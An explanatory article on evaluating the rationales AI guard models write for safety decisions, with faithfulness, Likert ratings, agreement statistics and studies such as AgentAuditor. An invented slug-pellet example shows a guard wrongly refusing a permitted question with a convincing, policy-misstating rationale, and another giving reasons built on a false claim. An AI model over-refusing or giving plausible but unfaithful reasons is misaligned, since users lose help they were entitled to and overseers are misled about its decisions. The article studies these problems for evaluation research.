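# Expert ratings and preference votes on the reasons AI models give for safety decisions

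## Safety decisions, rationales and what makes a rationale good

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, check what goes into those models and what comes out. There is far too much text for people to read, so other models do much of the checking. They block a request, let an answer through, or flag an action an agent has just taken. A *safety decision* is a model's verdict on whether a request, a piece of content, an answer or an action is safe, or on what to do about it. Many of these models also write a *rationale*, the text a model gives as its reasons for a safety decision, either before or after the decision.

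If a model only answers "unsafe", a human reviewer has very little to go on. A rationale gives the reviewer something to check, and gives a user whose request the system blocked something to dispute. Researchers therefore want to know which rationales are good, and they often ask experts to score each one on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, or to read two side by side and vote for the better one. The resulting numbers may not be comparable, because "good" can mean that a rationale convinces its reader, is correct, matches how the model actually decided, or helps someone do a job, and a rationale can do any one of these without the others. It is a separate question whether a highly rated rationale is evidence of a better decision.

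### Three kinds of rationale

The simplest kind comes with the label of a *guard model*, a model that labels requests, answers or agent actions as safe or unsafe. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort guard models by whether and when they write reasons. Meta's Llama Guard gives only a label. GuardReasoner writes a rationale first, about 270 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its largest version, and then the label. ThinkGuard gives the label first and then an explanation for anyone who wants one. Their own system, also called REALGUARD, works through the case in *latent states*, which are lists of numbers that never become words, and a separate small model writes an explanation only when an auditor asks.

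Speed accounts for much of this variety. GuardReasoner's largest version takes 792 milliseconds per case because it writes out its reasoning before giving a label. REALGUARD's largest version takes 57 milliseconds to label a case, and another 245 when someone wants an explanation.

A rationale can influence a decision only if the model writes the rationale first. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the two possible orders as probabilities, where x is the input, y the decision and z the explanation. A model that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the decision can depend on the explanation. A model that decides first draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation can't have affected the decision. The later explanation can still be true, just as a person can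 accurately explain a choice the next day. Writing the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it influences the decision. Sun notes that a coherent chain of reasoning may still be a justification for an answer that other factors produced.

Some guards reconstruct their written reasoning after making a decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that decides without written reasoning and can produce a reasoning text on request. The paper finds that this text closely resembles the reasoning of the older model that taught the guard. The resemblance is evidence of how well the guard imitates its teacher's prose, but only weak evidence of why it chose its label.

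A second kind of rationale applies a written policy to the case before the model answers. The policy sets out what the system must not help with and how to treat borderline cases. The model reads the policy and the message, writes out how the policy applies to the message, and then acts. A chat assistant can do this before deciding whether to help, refuse, or help in part, and a guard can do it before assigning a label. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard and writes its process as C → R → Y, where C is a safety constitution, R is the reasoning and Y is the decision. A rater can check the rationale against the constitution, including whether it contains the rules the rationale relies on.

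This guard's training examples come from a teacher model that was given the correct label before it wrote the reasoning. So even though the guard writes its rationale before its decision when it runs, that rationale may imitate reasoning written to fit a decision that was already given.

The third kind is an analysis of an agent's action log. An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by running commands or sending email, and the log records its steps. A judge model reads the log and writes down what went wrong, if anything did. In *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the judge first tags each log with the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. It then looks up the three most similar past cases and their reasoning, and uses them as examples for its own reasoning and its verdict of safe or unsafe. Logs are harder to judge than single messages because,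 as Luo and colleagues point out, small problems can compound across steps. A rationale may therefore have to explain a danger that no single step contains, and a rater has to read the whole log to tell whether the rationale succeeds.

### Who counts as an expert, and what an expert can check

An expert rater may be a domain professional (such as a vet, nurse or chemist), a policy specialist who writes or applies content rules, or an AI safety researcher who studies how models fail. Studies tend to call all of these "experts", and the entry requirements can be modest. Luo and colleagues asked for at least three months of research experience in the safety and security of language models. Their paper gives the number of raters as five in one place and six in another. All the raters went through the same training and saw ten worked examples before rating.

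Three months is not long, but these people could evidently do the basic job. When they labelled 300 logs themselves, their average accuracy ranged from 93% to 99% across six datasets, though the paper's own team supplied the reference labels for five of the six. By contrast, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, designed a checklist for judging explanations that is meant to be simple enough for anyone to use. They tested it on reasoning and language tasks, where ordinary readers know most of what they need, but safety cases often depend on specialist facts.

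Those facts are the first thing an expert can check. If a rationale gives a figure for a toxic dose, a vet can tell whether it is right, while most other people would have to trust it. A policy specialist can tell whether a rationale states the policy's rule correctly, including any exceptions. Experts can also notice what a rationale leaves out. This is probably the most valuable thing they do and the hardest to do reliably, because the rater must already know which risks the case carries. Raters with different expertise will therefore catch different faults in the same text. A safety researcher may see at once that an agent had no permission to delete a folder but miss a wrong drug dose three lines later.

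This knowledge doesn't let a rater see the model's internal computation, the arithmetic that turned the input into the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched its workings, they wouldn't need the explanation. On this view, people rating a rationale's quality can only judge how convincing it is.

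Models write reasoning text step by step, and later steps seem to build on earlier ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. The researchers used texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving school maths problems. They deleted one sentence and had the model rewrite a later target sentence with randomness turned off. If the new sentence meant something quite different, they counted the deleted one as having mattered. They then showed 80 university graduates a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which one of the four had mattered. As a hint, participants also saw the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

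The participants picked correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 50%, and people with a science or engineering background did no better than the others. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%. On Qwen-3's texts the participants averaged 21%, worse than guessing, so it seems that what looks important to readers can mislead them about what influences the model.

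The participants were not safety experts, and the texts were not rationales for safety decisions. The test was also about links between single sentences, which is a narrower question than what produced a final verdict. But every reader could follow the subject matter, and that didn't help them. A vet's knowledge of poisons is also knowledge of subject matter, so it may not help either.

### Four properties a rationale can have

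Jacovi and Goldberg define *plausibility* as how convincing a rationale is to the person reading it. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, so a rationale that convinces a moderator can seem absurd to a toxicologist. Sun uses the word a little more broadly, to cover whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable.

*Soundness* is whether the rationale's facts are true and its steps support its conclusion. It doesn't depend on who is reading. A rationale is unsound if it relies on a false claim or makes a bad inference, even if the rest is right.

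A rationale's *faithfulness* is, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process in reaching its decision. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies, so no method ever proposed would meet a strict yes-or-no standard. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

*Usefulness* is whether the rationale helps its reader do a task better, such as catching a wrong decision. It depends on the reader and the task. A rationale that helps an engineer repair a guard may be worthless to a moderator with thirty seconds per case. Testing usefulness requires measuring whether readers do the task better with rationales, because they may feel helped even if they don't.

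Finer divisions exist, and Li and colleagues work with twelve attributes, but these four are enough to show where expert judgments can mislead.

Plausibility and faithfulness are the pair that people most often confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, that "may be the worst-case scenario". A judge given no explanation knows that the grounds are missing, and one given a poor explanation has a reason to be suspicious. A convincing account of reasoning that never took place removes the suspicion without correcting the error, and the defendant's liberty may depend on the decision. The same problem arises when a moderator reads a persuasive paragraph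 about weapons but the guard in fact reacted to the user's name.

Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test for faithfulness by intervening on the model. One widely used test, which Sun describes, inserts a word into the input. If the decision changes, the word made a difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Tests like this are proxies, because researchers can't observe the model's reasoning directly. They therefore have no known correct answers to check the tests against, and the tests don't always agree with each other.

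Studies use the names of these properties inconsistently, which affects how their results should be read. On the "reasoning soundness" scale in the AgentAuditor study, experts rate how reasonable or valid the logical steps *appear*, which is a measure of plausibility. Their ratings carry some information about soundness, since experts catch errors that others miss, but unsound reasoning can still seem sound to an expert when the error lies outside their field. The *Rubrik's Cube* checklist has an item called plausibility that applies to the evidence in an explanation. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity, their word for faithfulness, because it concerns the inner workings of AI models and they wanted a checklist for explanations in general. They did separate language from content, because models sometimes write text that is good only on the surface.

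### An example: the dog and the slug pellets

Suppose a user writes that their dog has eaten some slug pellets and asks how much is dangerous. A guard model has to label the request. Suppose also that its policy forbids advice on harming animals but expressly allows questions about an animal that has already swallowed something, so the right label is "safe". Here are three rationales the guard might produce.

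R1 is long and polished, and it defends the label "unsafe":

> The user asks how much of a toxic substance is dangerous. The user says a pet has already been exposed, but this cannot be verified, and information about toxic doses could easily help someone harm an animal on purpose. The policy prohibits guidance that would facilitate cruelty to animals and makes no exception for emergencies. Because the potential harm is irreversible, the cautious course is to decline. The request is therefore unsafe.

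R2 defends the same label, badly:

> Pellets is poison, and there is "how much", so it is asking poison amount. Poison amount is bad. Unsafe.

R3 reaches the right label in a few words:

> User is a vet. Professional question. Safe.

Nothing in the message suggests that the user is a vet.

To fill in the faithfulness column, we need to know what happened inside the models, and because the example is invented, we can decide that ourselves. We assume that the guard behind R1 and R2 reacts to any message that pairs a pesticide with a question about quantity, and that changing either part flips the label. We also assume that the guard behind R3 reacted to the words "my dog". The rationale is for a moderator, who must either keep the label or overturn it.

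| | Label | Plausibility | Soundness | Faithfulness | Usefulness to the moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Unsafe (wrong) | High | Low: gets the policy wrong | Low | Negative: supports keeping a wrong block |
| R2 | Unsafe (wrong) | Low | Low: the conclusion doesn't follow | High | High: exposes the mistake |
| R3 | Safe (right) | Middling | Low: false claim about the user | Low | Mixed |

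R1 is a small example of Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case. It reads as if a careful person had weighed things up, and a hurried moderator will probably let the block stand. A policy specialist would catch the sentence about emergencies, while a vet might be quicker to notice that R1 never considers that the dog may need treatment. Neither could tell from the text that the weighing-up had nothing to do with the label.

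R2 would score badly on almost any rating sheet, but it is the rationale a moderator should hope to get. Its clumsy wording reveals the guard's actual rule, which anyone can see is silly, and an engineer could use it to fix the guard. This is partly luck, because clumsy writing isn't generally a sign that a rationale is faithful.

With R3 the moderator still has the right label. But a moderator who checks the claim and finds it false may overturn a correct decision, and one who believes it may conclude that dose questions are fine from vets but suspect from owners. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this sort of error in real image guards that correctly labelled a picture harmful but gave the wrong reason.

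All three rationales are unsound. R1 and R2 argue for the wrong label, and under a policy as clear as this one, a rationale that does so must either contain a false claim or use reasoning that doesn't establish its conclusion. Where a policy leaves room for judgment, a reasonable argument can still lead to the wrong label. R3 shows that a rationale can be unsound even when its label is right.

### Each property without the others

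R1 has plausibility and nothing else. The other three properties can turn up alone as well.

A rationale can be sound without being convincing, helpful or connected with how the guard decided. For example, a separate model with no access to the guard's internal states could derive "safe" from the policy in forty cross-referenced clauses. Every line would be true and every step valid, but no moderator would read past the sixth clause.

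An explanation can be useful without being convincing, true or faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that explains its answers by marking which words of the input mattered. It marks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The markings never reflect the model's decision process, but users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking markings and distrust those with marked punctuation, and they do better at their task. The explanation for a wrong answer convinces nobody and is false as an account of what mattered, but it still helps because users can tell from it that they shouldn't trust the answer. We therefore can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it improves users' performance.

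An explanation can count as faithful and still tell the reader nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks some words from the input and a predictor that gives an answer based only on those words. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the words, for example by picking words near the start for one answer and near the end for the other. A reader would then learn nothing from the words themselves. To check whether this could be happening, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model on only the positions of the words selected from a set of film reviews. For one such system, it recovered the decision 69% of the time, compared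 with 50% for guessing. This shows that the positions contain information about the decision, though it doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

Their paper also objects to the word "rationale", partly because it suggests a human-like intent behind the selection, which the model may not have. The objection is fair, but the word is standard in safety work. It is safest to read it as a name for a piece of text that may have had nothing to do with the decision.

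### Decision, rationale and link

In slug-pellet cases R1 and R3, the label follows from the rationale. The rationale is wrong in both cases, but the label is wrong only in R1. Another guard might write a careful, correct account of why a worried owner should get an answer, and then output "unsafe". Its decision would be wrong because it doesn't follow from the rationale. Scoring only the labels wouldn't distinguish this guard from the one behind R1, and scoring only the rationales would give it the top score.

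This happens in practice. Wang, Chu and colleagues call it over-enforcement when the reasoning points to "safe" and the label is "unsafe", and under-enforcement when the reasoning identifies a harm and the guard lets the content through anyway. A guard with ordinary training on written rationales did both. To measure the problem they use two scores. *Policy grounding* is whether the rationale applies the written policy correctly to the input. *Decision entailment* is whether the decision follows from the rationale. Their overall consistency score is a weighted average:

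S = λ · (policy grounding) + (1 − λ) · (decision entailment)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. A guard can misread a message, reason impeccably from the misreading, act on its reasoning, and score well on decision entailment at least.

Consistency and accuracy are still related, but loosely. When Wang, Chu and colleagues grouped cases by consistency, the less consistent groups also had less accurate labels. They also tested two versions of their larger guard, each with one part of the training removed. The two had nearly identical consistency scores, 9.13 and 9.11, which measure how well a guard applies the policy and follows its own reasoning. But their F1 scores on harmful requests, which balance missed harms against false alarms, differed by a sizeable margin, at 75.9 and 81.1.

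Decision entailment covers only whether the label follows logically from the rationale's text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what caused the label. A rationale can entail its label perfectly and still be unfaithful, as R1 is.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a rater's approval depends little on whether an explanation reflects what caused the decision. They trained two explanation writers. One received the conversation and the guard's latent states, the numbers the guard had used to reach its decision. The other received only the conversation, so it had no access to the decision it was explaining. An LLM judge, a language model standing in for a human rater, marked each explanation as acceptable or not. Human evaluators who checked 386 explanations agreed with the judge on acceptability 95% of the time. With access to the latent states, 86% of explanations were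 acceptable for the smaller of two guards and 88% for the larger. Without access, 84% were acceptable.

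## Scoring each rationale on a Likert scale

The LLM judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment had two options, acceptable and not acceptable, but experts usually have more. On a *Likert scale*, a short ordered scale with labelled points, a rater scores each rationale, typically from 1 to 5, without comparing it with the others.

### Building the scale

A good scale measures one quality per question. Suppose a question asks how clear and accurate a rationale is. In the slug-pellet example, the rationale defending the wrong label is very clear but not at all accurate, so one rater might compromise on a 3 while another might score only the quality that matters more to them. Nobody could tell from the scores which approach a rater had taken.

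Each point also needs a label, or *anchor*, that tells raters what it means. Without anchors, a 4 might be praise from one expert and mild disappointment from another. Here is an invented scale for the soundness of a guard model's rationales:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The conclusion depends on a false claim about the case or the policy |
| 2 | The claims are true but don't support the conclusion |
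| 3 | The conclusion holds, though a minor claim is false |
| 4 | The claims are true and the conclusion follows, but the reader has to fill in a step |
| 5 | Every claim is true and every step is there |

The polished slug-pellet rationale gets 1 because it misstates the policy. The one that mistook the user for a vet also gets 1, and the clumsy one gets 2. With anchors like these, raters go back to the text to look for something specific, whereas with "poor" and "excellent" they tend to rate their general impression.

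Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took similar care in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of how alike people find two AI-written answers. Their guidelines define all five points on the scale, the lowest being "as different as two answers to this question could be". The rating screen labels only points 1, 3 and 5, to avoid clutter.

Giving raters fewer points to choose from may not make them agree more. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the rationales of human forecasters on a five-point scale. Across 850 pairs of raters, the average correlation between two people's scores was a modest 0.33, and it fell to 0.26 when the researchers merged the five points into three groups. Merging points afterwards isn't quite the same as giving raters a three-point scale, but the drop suggests that most of the disagreement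 wasn't about which of two neighbouring points to choose.

### Why averages can mislead

One-point steps on the invented scale aren't necessarily equal. Going from 2 to 3 turns an argument that fails into one that works, while going from 4 to 5 saves the reader a little effort. Scores like these are *ordinal*, which means they show which rationale is better but not by how much.

Averaging Likert scores treats the points on the scale as equally spaced. Suppose two rationales from guard A score 4 and 4, and two from guard B score 5 and 2. A wins, with an average of 4 to B's 3.5. If the designers had numbered the top point 8 instead of 5, the order of the points and the experts' opinions would be the same, but B would average 5 and win.

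*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that averages can give the wrong result even when a rater thinks of the steps as equal, because scores are rounded. Suppose a rater has a precise private value for each text, between 0 and 5, and rounds it up to get a score. Two of guard A's rationales are worth 3.0 each to this rater, so they score 3 and 3. Two of guard B's are worth 3.1 and 2.1, so they score 4 and 3. The rater values A's rationales more, at 3.0 on average against 2.6, but B gets the higher average score, 3.5 against 3.

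Rounding can reverse a preference only when the true averages are less than a point apart. This still matters because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales to evaluate generated text. Thirty-one treated the points as evenly spaced, and only one of those gave a reason.

They then tested the usual procedure, averaging scores on a five-point scale, on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Earlier research had led them to expect five preferences, for instance that readers would prefer each size to the next smaller one. Average scores recovered two of the five. Their own method, in which people estimate how often they would prefer one system to another, recovered all five. The test assumes that the expected preferences are the real ones, and stories, unlike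 rationales about a clear policy, have no right answer. Still, it shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

A large gap between averages on a well-anchored scale probably still reflects a real difference, especially if the researchers also publish how many rationales got each score. Medians and rank-based tests use only the order of the points, so they don't assume equal steps between them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prefer a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, which removes the rounding. But it doesn't give raters a shared idea of what 70 means, which anchors are meant to provide.

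### Thresholds and failure rates

An absolute score can do one thing that a choice between two rationales can't. The better of two rationales may still be terrible, and a vote for it won't reveal this. With scores, researchers can decide in advance which ones count as unacceptable and then compute a *failure rate*, the share of rationales at or below that point:

failure rate = (number of rationales scoring at or below the threshold) / (number of rationales scored)

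On the invented scale, a rationale that scores 1 or 2 doesn't support its conclusion, so 2 is a natural threshold for failure. Suppose one guard's four rationales all score 3, and another's score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both guards average 3, but the first has a failure rate of zero and the second has a failure rate of 50%.

For safety work, the failure rate is often more important than the average rating, because an average lets good outputs offset a bad one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that if a company can't release a system that ever produces slurs, even a small chance of one can make the system unusable, however good the rest of its output is. A guard that occasionally invents an exception to its policy may be unusable for the same reason.

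Researchers have to set the threshold before they see the scores, or they can pick one that makes their system look good. They also have to decide how to combine raters' scores. If five experts give a rationale 5 and one gives it 1, the average is 4.3, which would pass most reasonable thresholds. But the 1 may come from the only vet on the panel, who noticed that the toxic dose was wrong. When raters have different expertise, it makes sense to count a rationale as a possible failure if any of them scores it below the threshold, and then to find out why.

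### The AgentAuditor ratings

Luo and colleagues used Likert scales to test AgentAuditor, their method for judging agents' action logs with the help of similar past cases. They drew 100 logs at random from their own benchmark, 50 about attacks on agents and 50 about harm that agents cause without being attacked. Two models, Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking and QwQ-32B, analysed every log both with and without AgentAuditor, producing 400 texts.

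Six experts scored the texts independently, producing 2,400 sets of scores. That total fits six experts and not five, the paper's other figure, because five people would have produced only 2,000 sets. Each set contains a score from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the expert rates | Anchor for 1 | Anchor for 3 | Anchor for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | How logical and easy to follow the steps are | "Very confusing / Hard to follow" | "Neutral / Average" | "Very logical / Easy to follow" |
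| Reasoning soundness | How reasonable or valid the steps appear | "Very unreasonable / Flawed" | "Neutral / Average" | "Very reasonable / Valid" |
| Completeness | How far the text appears to cover the relevant risks | "Very incomplete / Misses many key points" | "Mostly complete / Covers main key points" | "Very complete / Covers all explicit key points" |

The texts written with AgentAuditor scored higher on all three dimensions with both models. The experts agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

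The design's strengths are that every point has an anchor, the dimensions have separate questions, and the raters had no part in building the benchmark. The results are harder to use because Luo and colleagues show the experts' scores only as averages in radar charts. A reader can see which condition scored highest but can't get the exact gap between conditions or a failure rate. The 7,200 individual scores behind the charts would be enough to calculate both.

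The wording of the scales limits what the scores can mean. Raters judge only how sound and complete a rationale appears. The question about structure combines being logical with being easy to follow, though a bad argument can be easy to follow. A 3 is neutral for soundness but positive for completeness, so a rationale that scores 3 on both isn't equally good at both.

The experts also did not have to be specialists in the subject of the log. The required three months of safety research is reasonable preparation for spotting an agent that has obeyed a malicious instruction. It may not be enough for judging whether a series of fund transfers has left a customer dangerously short of cash, which is one of the paper's examples of a risk that builds up over several steps.

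The biggest problem is that the two conditions produced different kinds of text. AgentAuditor's stored examples follow a template with a heading for each part of the log: the user's input, the agent's thinking, outside resources and the agent's response. Each part gets an analysis and then an assessment, and an overall verdict follows. A model shown three such examples will tend to write the same way. For the other condition, Luo and colleagues took a prompt from *R-Judge* (2024), an earlier test of whether language models notice risks in agents' logs. That prompt contains no examples, only an instruction to analyse whether the agent's actions were safe before giving a label.

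Experts were scoring structure and completeness, and a text with a heading for every part of the log will look well organised and thorough, but headings don't improve its reasoning. The example in AgentAuditor's own template includes the line "Thinking process is incomplete regarding safety concerns, so it is safe." The conclusion doesn't follow, and if anything the premise supports the opposite conclusion, but the line fits the template's structure, so a busy reader could easily miss the error.

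In describing the ratings, Luo and colleagues don't mention controlling for length or hiding from the experts which texts came from AgentAuditor. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, reports that its two experts could not see the models' identities, the reference labels, the automated scores or each other's judgments. Hiding names wouldn't have been enough for AgentAuditor, because the headings would have identified its texts. In a fairer comparison, the plain models would have filled in the same headings at about the same length, without help from past cases.

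So the ratings are decent evidence that experts preferred what AgentAuditor wrote, but weak evidence that its reasoning was better. They also don't show whether the reasoning improved its verdicts. Luo and colleagues tested that separately by switching off parts of the system.

### What alpha measures

An alpha of 0.86 sounds like strong support for the scores. Luo and colleagues treat anything above 0.67 as acceptable and anything above 0.8 as good, and these are common cut-offs. What the number means depends on how it is built:

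alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two raters each score four rationales, and disagreement is measured by squared differences. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for each rationale. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all 28 possible pairs of the eight scores, regardless of which rationale they belong to. This is how much two scores would differ if they were unrelated.

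Suppose the raters give the four rationales (5,5), (4,5), (2,1) and (1,1). They differ by one point on two rationales and agree on the other two, so the observed disagreement is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The eight pooled scores include both high and low values, so the average squared difference across all pairs is much larger, at 208/28, or about 7.43. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/7.43, or about 0.93.

Suppose they now give (5,5), (4,5), (5,4) and (4,4). They differ by one point on two rationales and agree on two, so the observed disagreement is still 0.5. But the pool now contains only 4s and 5s. Sixteen of the 28 pairs differ, each by one point, so the expected disagreement is 16/28, or about 0.57. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/(16/28), or about 0.13.

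The raters disagreed by the same amount both times, but alpha changed because the rationales in one set ranged from terrible to excellent, while those in the other were all fairly good. Luo and colleagues used a version of alpha for ordinal scores, which measures distance by rank, but variation in quality among the rationales affects it in the same way.

Their study had a likely source of variety, namely the two kinds of text. Suppose two raters score a pair of AgentAuditor's texts (5,4) and (4,5), and a pair of plain analyses (2,1) and (1,2). They never once give the same score. Within each pair of texts, they disagree about which is better. Here are all three cases together:

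| Scores from two raters | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5), (4,5), (2,1), (1,1) | 0.5 | 7.43 | 0.93 |
| (5,5), (4,5), (5,4), (4,4) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| (5,4), (4,5), (2,1), (1,2) | 1 | 5.71 | 0.825 |

In the bottom row, the raters agree only that one kind of text is better than the other, yet alpha is still above 0.8. Alpha for either kind of text alone is −0.5, which is worse than chance. This example is invented and extreme, and there is no reason to think that AgentAuditor's raters behaved this way, but a single alpha for all 400 texts can't rule it out. Luo and colleagues describe calculating alpha for each dimension but report only one figure. A separate alpha for each dimension within each condition would have been much more informative.

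Low alpha values need the same care. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), experts rated explanations of how an automatic controller ran systems such as greenhouses. Alpha was 0.26 for clarity and only 0.12 for accuracy. These explanations all came from one method, so they may have varied less in quality than AgentAuditor's 400 texts. According to the paper, its experts agreed more about which explanations were better than about how good each one was. In Qiu and colleagues' study of similarity, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.61 across questions, although two people's scores were within a point of each other about 80% of the time.

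A high alpha, even when accurate, shows only that raters agree. If six safety researchers all believe the same wrong figure for a toxic dose, they will all give a high score to a rationale that repeats it. Shared training makes this more likely because it can teach everyone the same bad habits. To find out whether raters are right, researchers need to check the ratings against evidence from outside them. *R-Judge* offers one method, in which people described the actual risk in each unsafe log and a scorer checked whether a model's analysis had identified it. An analysis that sounds sensible but misses the risk does badly on this test, though the test is only as good as the written descriptions.

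### Ceiling effects

A scale can't show which rationales are better if nearly all of them get top marks. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ran into this *ceiling effect* in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They trained models to base their explanations on the same words of a question as their answers. To check whether the training had made the explanations less plausible, they had three graduate students score 80 explanations from 1 (implausible) to 3 (highly plausible). The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

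On a three-point scale, an average of 2.92 means that at least 92% of the scores were 3s, since every lower score is at least one point below 3. For the trained models, at least 88% were 3s. This left almost no room for one explanation to score higher than another, yet the explanations did differ in other ways. Before any training, one of the models wrote five explanations for each question, and the researchers measured how closely the words each explanation relied on matched the words the answer relied on. On one dataset, the correlation averaged 0.32 for the best of the five and 0.05 for the worst.

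Admoni and colleagues call the student ratings a sanity check and don't offer them as a test of faithfulness. The ceiling does little harm to a sanity check, because scores at the top can still fall, so the ratings would have shown a large drop in plausibility, though not an improvement. The ceiling also inflates simple percentages of agreement, which the paper describes as high. Two raters who each give a 3 at random 92% of the time will both give a 3 about 85% of the time.

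The remedy is to make the top of the scale harder to reach. Adding points to the scale helps only if their anchors separate good rationales from very good ones. For example, the anchor "plausible" might become "plausible, and deals with the strongest reason for the opposite decision". Using harder cases also helps. A small pilot will usually reveal the problem before the researchers use up their experts' time.

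### Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters never give a 5, while others give one to anything that isn't wrong. Anchors reduce these differences but don't remove them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, had three specialists in chemical and biological safety score 50 transcripts of models' defences and 50 responses for harm. One specialist was consistently stricter than the others and scored only in steps of five. On the four parts of the harm score, their highest marks were 20, 20, 15 and 20, while both colleagues went up to 25. Alpha was still 0.80 for defence and 0.82 for harm, so good overall agreement doesn't mean that all raters use the scale in the same way.

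If strict raters happen to see more of one system's rationales, that system will look worse even if its rationales are just as good. When researchers compare two systems, the best remedy is for every rater to score the same texts from both. A harsh rater then lowers both averages, and the comparison still holds. This is one of the better features of AgentAuditor's study.

Some researchers instead rescale each person's scores so that everyone has the same average and spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that this may not work, for instance when a rater sees some steps on the scale as larger than others. Rescaling also makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate, because a rescaled score no longer corresponds to an anchor such as "the conclusion depends on a false claim". To measure a failure rate, raters need to share the same threshold, which they can learn by seeing examples on either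 side of it before they start. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend reference texts for the very best and very worst output, though they think this is only possible where good answers are fairly alike. Rationales under a clear policy might be similar enough for this.

LLM judges can have the same problem. The judge in *FUSE* ranked the defence transcripts much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but its scores were on average 23.8 points higher. Either set of scores could have been used to pick the best transcript, but applying the same threshold to both would have given very different failure rates.

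### The halo effect

A rater who likes one thing about a rationale may score it higher on everything else. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. It is a particular worry with language models because they write so well, and fluent prose may raise the score a rationale gets for soundness.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), people rated explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. Their scores on five dimensions were so closely correlated that a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation. The paper interprets this as evidence that all five reflect one notion of perceived quality, and it averages them. That may be right, since good explanations can be good in several ways at once. But a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and score every dimension to match it, would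 have produced the same result. Either explanation could also account for AgentAuditor's lead on all three of its dimensions.

Qiu and colleagues tested for the halo effect in their study. They took three pairs of answers that were unusually different in meaning and edited the answers in each pair to share surface features such as headings, bullet points and opening phrases. Eight people rated each pair for overall similarity and, a day later, for meaning and form separately. They saw the instructions for the second round only after finishing the first. Compared with ordinary pairs of low similarity, the edited pairs scored much higher for form, around 4 against 2.7, and lower for meaning, so the matching form didn't mislead people when they rated meaning separately. But the edited pairs' overall scores were at least as high as those of the ordinary pairs, so matching form seems to have made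 up for the difference in meaning.

Three pairs is a very small test, and form is a legitimate part of overall similarity. But the method would carry over well to safety rationales. Researchers could take a rationale with a known false claim, write one version in polished prose and another in plain prose, and mix both in with the rest. If experts score the polished version higher for soundness, the difference directly measures the halo effect. To reduce it, experts can score every rationale for soundness in one round and for clarity in another, or different experts can score different dimensions. Both options take more work than asking for all the scores at once, because someone has to read every rationale again.

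## Choosing the better of two rationales

An expert who scores rationales from 1 to 5 has to apply the same standard across hundreds of texts, and many of the problems with Likert scores arise because people can't. In a *pairwise preference vote*, a rater reads two rationales for the same case and picks the better one. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, argue that this is easier because the rater only has to compare two items. Votes can also pick up differences that scores miss. Liang and colleagues cite studies by Amazon's Alexa team in which people gave several chatbot conversations the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them.

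### Setting up the vote

For a fair vote, the two rationales should concern the same case, be similar in length and format, and preferably defend the same label. A rater who thinks a label is wrong may vote against even a good rationale for it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has models explain their moderation decisions in two or three sentences, with exact quotations from the policy. Explanations written this way will look much alike, so raters must judge them mostly on content. But the same instructions exclude the model's reasoning process and any alternatives it considered, which an expert might have wanted to check.

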